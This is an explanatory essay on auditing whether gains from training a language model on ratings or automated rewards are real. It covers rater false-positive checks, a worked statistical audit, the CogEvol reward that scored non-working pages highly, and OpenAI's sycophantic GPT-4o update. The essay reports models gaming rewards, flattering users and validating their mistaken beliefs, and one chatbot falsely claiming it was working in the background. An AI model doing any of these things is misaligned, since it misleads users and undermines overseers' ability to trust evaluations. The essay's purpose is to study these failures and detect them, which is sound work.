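The easiest check is to mix answers already known to be right or wrong into the ones people rate, and track how often raters accept the wrong ones (their false positive rate) from one model version to the next. This takes two sets of wrong answers. The first is a fixed set of old ones, shown to raters who haven't seen them before. If raters start accepting more of these, they have become less careful. The second is a fresh set of the new version's own wrong answers. If raters accept more of these but do as well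 as ever on the fixed set, the model's errors have become harder to spot, which the fixed set alone would not show.

The fresh set is easy to build from questions that experts have already settled. Once pharmacists have established that ibuprofen and lisinopril interact, anyone can mark an answer wrong if it denies the interaction. The comparison should cover only questions that both versions got wrong, as in the study by Wen and colleagues.

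Planted questions only cover topics that somebody thought of, so experts without a time limit should also re-rate a random sample of the answers that raters approved, since training on the ratings encourages more answers like those. The sample should include some rejected answers too, so that the experts don't know the raters' verdicts and the developer can estimate how many answers are right overall.

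Someone should then go through the disagreements, because the verdict that looks more careful isn't always right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares an automated fact-checker that had web access with people who judged the same claims. The two agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the fact-checker tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Ideally, inspectors should not know which verdict came from which source, since a company may hope its own grader is right.

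The developer can now compare the gain on the trained signal with the gain on held-out ones. If the training raters' approval rises by ten points and pharmacists find that the share of correct answers rose by eight, most of the gain is probably real. If the pharmacists find no improvement, the gain probably isn't real. It also helps to know which evaluations could have influenced the training. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests the company had built after training.

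The developer should check whether the model's answers have become longer, sound more certain or contain more praise, including praise for the user and for its own work. Simple word counts will show most of these changes. The changes don't prove gaming, but they are more suspicious in answers that experts have marked as wrong.

Sometimes this check shows that longer answers explain little of a higher score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that the new model scored 56.6 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 40.7 for an earlier one. Its answers were also 119 characters longer on average. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, a penalty it estimated by running several models at different levels of wordiness. At that rate, the extra length explains about 0.35 points of the 15.9-point gain. OpenAI reports no similar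 adjustment for a more confident tone.

### A worked audit

Suppose training raises raters' approval of a medical chatbot from 70% to 80%. Experts re-rate a random sample of answers from each version and find that 60% are right both times. Among the wrong answers, the share that raters had approved has risen from 35% to 55%. For every 1,000 answers, the figures fit together like this:

| | Before training | After training |
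|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 560 of 600 (93%) | 580 of 600 (97%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 140 of 400 (35%) | 220 of 400 (55%) |
| All answers approved | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 20% | 27.5% |

Raters approved 100 more answers, and 80 of those were wrong. If the false positive rate on the fixed set of old answers is still 35%, the raters are as careful as before and the chatbot's wrong answers have become more convincing.

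This conclusion needs a bigger sample than it may seem to. By the usual formula, detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 35% to 55% takes about 93 wrong answers from each version. Since 40% of the answers are wrong, the experts would have to check about 230 answers per version. But with samples of that size, the difference in correctness has a margin of error of about nine points, so the experts could find 60% of answers correct both times even if the chatbot's correctness had risen by almost as much as its approval rate.

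Narrowing that margin to five points takes about 740 answers per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. If exactly one version is right on 20% of the questions and the two do equally well overall, about 310 questions are enough. Checking both versions' answers to those questions would cost about $6,200 at $10 per answer. Re-rating only the approved answers would cost more, because the developer would need about 500 per version to detect the rise in wrong answers from 20% to 27.5%. The developer also still wouldn't know how many answers were right overall.

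### CogEvol

These checks are harder to interpret when a developer uses the same automated reward to train a model and to score it. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that make slides and interactive web pages for lessons. The reward used to train the models on interactive pages also produces their headline scores for those pages.

An early version of this reward judged only screenshots. When the team trained a small model on a larger share of games, its games got worse, scoring 12.1 points lower. A page with an attractive opening screen could earn a high reward even if its start button did nothing. The team fixed this by adding a probe, a program that opens each page in a browser, operates the controls and records what changes. A page now scores zero if no control the probe can operate has any effect. When the team retrained the model from the same starting point on the same data, its games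 improved by 5.8 points. The team also re-scored a larger model trained with the old reward, which got 18.8 out of 100 for games, compared with 57.6 for the version trained with the new reward.

A held-out score is useful only if the test can detect the fault in question. An outside benchmark that compares a page's structure with an expert-approved design didn't reveal the problem. The model trained on screenshots scored slightly higher on it than the corrected model (57.96 against 57.50), but a separate browser check found errors on 11 of its 127 pages and 4 of the corrected model's. The topics came from computer science, whereas the worst faults were in games.

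People also tried the pages by hand and found that 6 of 24 from an earlier build were unusable, compared with 3 of 30 from the released model. The samples are too small to rule out chance, and the prompts differed between rounds. But all eight games in the second round were playable, which is better evidence that the fix worked than a score from the reward used in training.

To compare the reward with human judgment, the team had a person rate 128 pages from 0 to 5 without seeing the reward's scores. After both scales were converted to run from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. The paper attributes the gap to the rater's greater use of low scores. The gap isn't clear evidence of gaming, because some of the pages came from a small model that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning and so couldn't have learned to exploit the reward.

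The team left the gap between the averages alone and was more interested in whether the reward put the pages in the right order. The judge had given full marks for scientific correctness to 91% of one model's pages, so the team rewrote its instructions to describe what each score means. The share then fell to 3%. The full reward's rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.711 to 0.749. That is fairly good agreement, although the sample mixed pages from a weak model and a strong one, which are easy to tell apart.

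The new rule gave zero to 18 of the 128 pages, including 13 that the human rater had given some credit for their appearance. The team kept the rule even though it widened the disagreement on those 13 pages, because partial credit would teach the model to produce more pages that look good but don't work.

A single measurement of the gap between a reward and human ratings can't show whether training caused it. The team would need people to rate pages from the same model before and after training. If the gap is 0.29 both times, people just give lower scores than the reward does. If it grows from 0.29 to 0.45, the model has probably learned to raise its reward in ways that don't raise human ratings as much.

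### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI had several kinds of test in place when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and still released a sycophantic model. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

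OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

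Before launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model | Users seemed to like it | It relied on users' approval and behaviour |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |

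The A/B test had the same bias as the new reward because OpenAI counted thumbs in both. Suppose 1,000 users each mention a mistaken belief, and they press thumbs-up on 20% of the answers that agree with them and 10% of those that correct them. A model that agrees with 300 of them and corrects the rest would get 130 thumbs-up. A model that agrees with 600 would get 160, so it would win the A/B test by giving twice as many people a wrong answer. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage, but these came from the same kinds of user and probably reflected the same preference for agreement.

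OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. That data may have done less harm than the other changes. But the A/B test would have been a poor safeguard, since users would tend to approve of a more agreeable model whatever had made it agreeable.

A few testers felt uneasy about an update that had good scores, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

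Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimisation, because a model trained on several rewards improves most on the easiest one. Some people he knows in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose, but he thinks it was a mistake in training and evaluation. He also quotes John Schulman, who worked on the over-optimisation study by Gao and colleagues, as saying that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. The same person did both in the thumbs data and in the A/B test.

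OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

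### What OpenAI has reported since

While training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. When it released the model in August 2025, it reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on live traffic, the chat model gave free users sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and paying users 75% less often.

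This is a large improvement, and the live results make it unlikely that the model merely adapted to the fixed prompts. But OpenAI has also made the absence of sycophancy a training target. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that such training may eventually teach models to flatter users in ways users don't notice. To test this, OpenAI could ask people who weren't involved in the training to look for subtler flattery.

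Later reports have covered related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced a test of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports on emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy before each launch, but readers of that card can't check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

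OpenAI has also developed a way to test a model on realistic conversations without counting users' approval. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fixed the graders' instructions in advance and ran the same graders on real traffic after release to check whether the earlier counts had correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

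The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, were right in 7. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. One kind of cheating occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. The graders are language models, so they could miss the same misbehaviour as the graders used in training. Outsiders could try something similar with public data. OpenAI did so with about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, though the predictions were weaker.

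Users' reactions can also help find faults without being used as a reward. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the chatbot kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. This method would probably miss much of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because people who enjoy flattery don't get upset by it.

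Tests by another company are useful because its staff didn't design the model's training. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's public models.

### When the signals disagree

A developer should give the most weight to evidence that wasn't used in training and could reveal the suspected fault. The number of people behind a signal matters less. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, and usage figures from the same users shouldn't count as three independent reasons to launch a model.

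Testers' hunches can be wrong too. Lambert points out that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, so a developer who acted on every hunch might never release anything. It is better to measure the suspected problem. If testers feel that a model is too eager to please, the developer can write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user states a mistaken opinion, then count how often the model switches to that opinion. A hundred pairs per version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25%. This might delay a launch by a few days, which is a minor drawback for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

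Live tests and stress tests can also give conflicting results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it said that live measurements show how common a problem is, while its offline tests use conversations close to the worst case. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI simulated conversations about self-harm with adversarial users. In these, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in its live tests. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

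The live result is more reassuring the more relevant conversations it included. Suppose the old model gave a dangerous reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new model in 3 of every 10,000. A live test with 20,000 conversations per model would turn up about two dangerous replies from the old model and six from the new one, too few to rule out chance. For rare and serious harms, the stress test therefore deserves more weight. OpenAI's decision also fits poorly with its 2025 promise to block launches based on indirect measurements even when A/B tests look good. In the decision's favour, the new model did better on the stress test than the version OpenAI had released in May, which broke the rules in 14.8% of messages.

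Developers find it easier to stop a launch if they set the conditions before seeing the results. For the medical chatbot, the company could agree not to launch if:

- experts find an approved answer that could seriously injure someone who followed it, and the old version didn't make that error
- more wrong answers per 1,000 get past the raters than before
- several testers independently describe the same fault and nobody has measured it

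The second condition uses the number of wrong answers because a higher false positive rate can be acceptable if the model makes far fewer errors. In the worked audit, the number of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 140 to 220. If training had also raised correctness to 80%, there would have been only 200 wrong answers, and raters would have approved 110 of them.

### Recalibrating or retiring an evaluation

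If raters can still tell right answers from wrong ones, the company may only need a stricter pass mark. Suppose the raters in the worked audit had scored each answer and approved those above a pass mark. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, the company could raise the mark until raters again approved 35% of the new version's wrong answers. They would still approve about 91% of the right ones, compared with 93% before training. Overall approval would fall to about 68%, and the ten-point gain would disappear.

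The company should test this on real scores, since those may not follow bell curves. It also needs fresh reference labels for each version. If it keeps training on the same ratings, it will probably have to raise the mark again.

If no pass mark separates right outputs from wrong ones, the monitor has been degraded and not just evaded, and the company should stop relying on it. The CogEvol team dealt with both problems. When most pages got high scores, clearer descriptions of each score helped the judge tell them apart. When games had buttons that didn't work, no pass mark could have helped, because a screenshot doesn't show whether a button works.

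An evaluation can also become less useful without anyone gaming it. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing a test of how its models handle requests for forbidden content, because recent models got almost perfect scores and the test no longer showed small changes. It replaced the test with a harder one based on real conversations. OpenAI also warns readers not to compare scores from different system cards directly, because its prompts, policies and graders change over time. The CogEvol team re-scores its earlier models whenever it revises its reward, to avoid mixing old and new scores.
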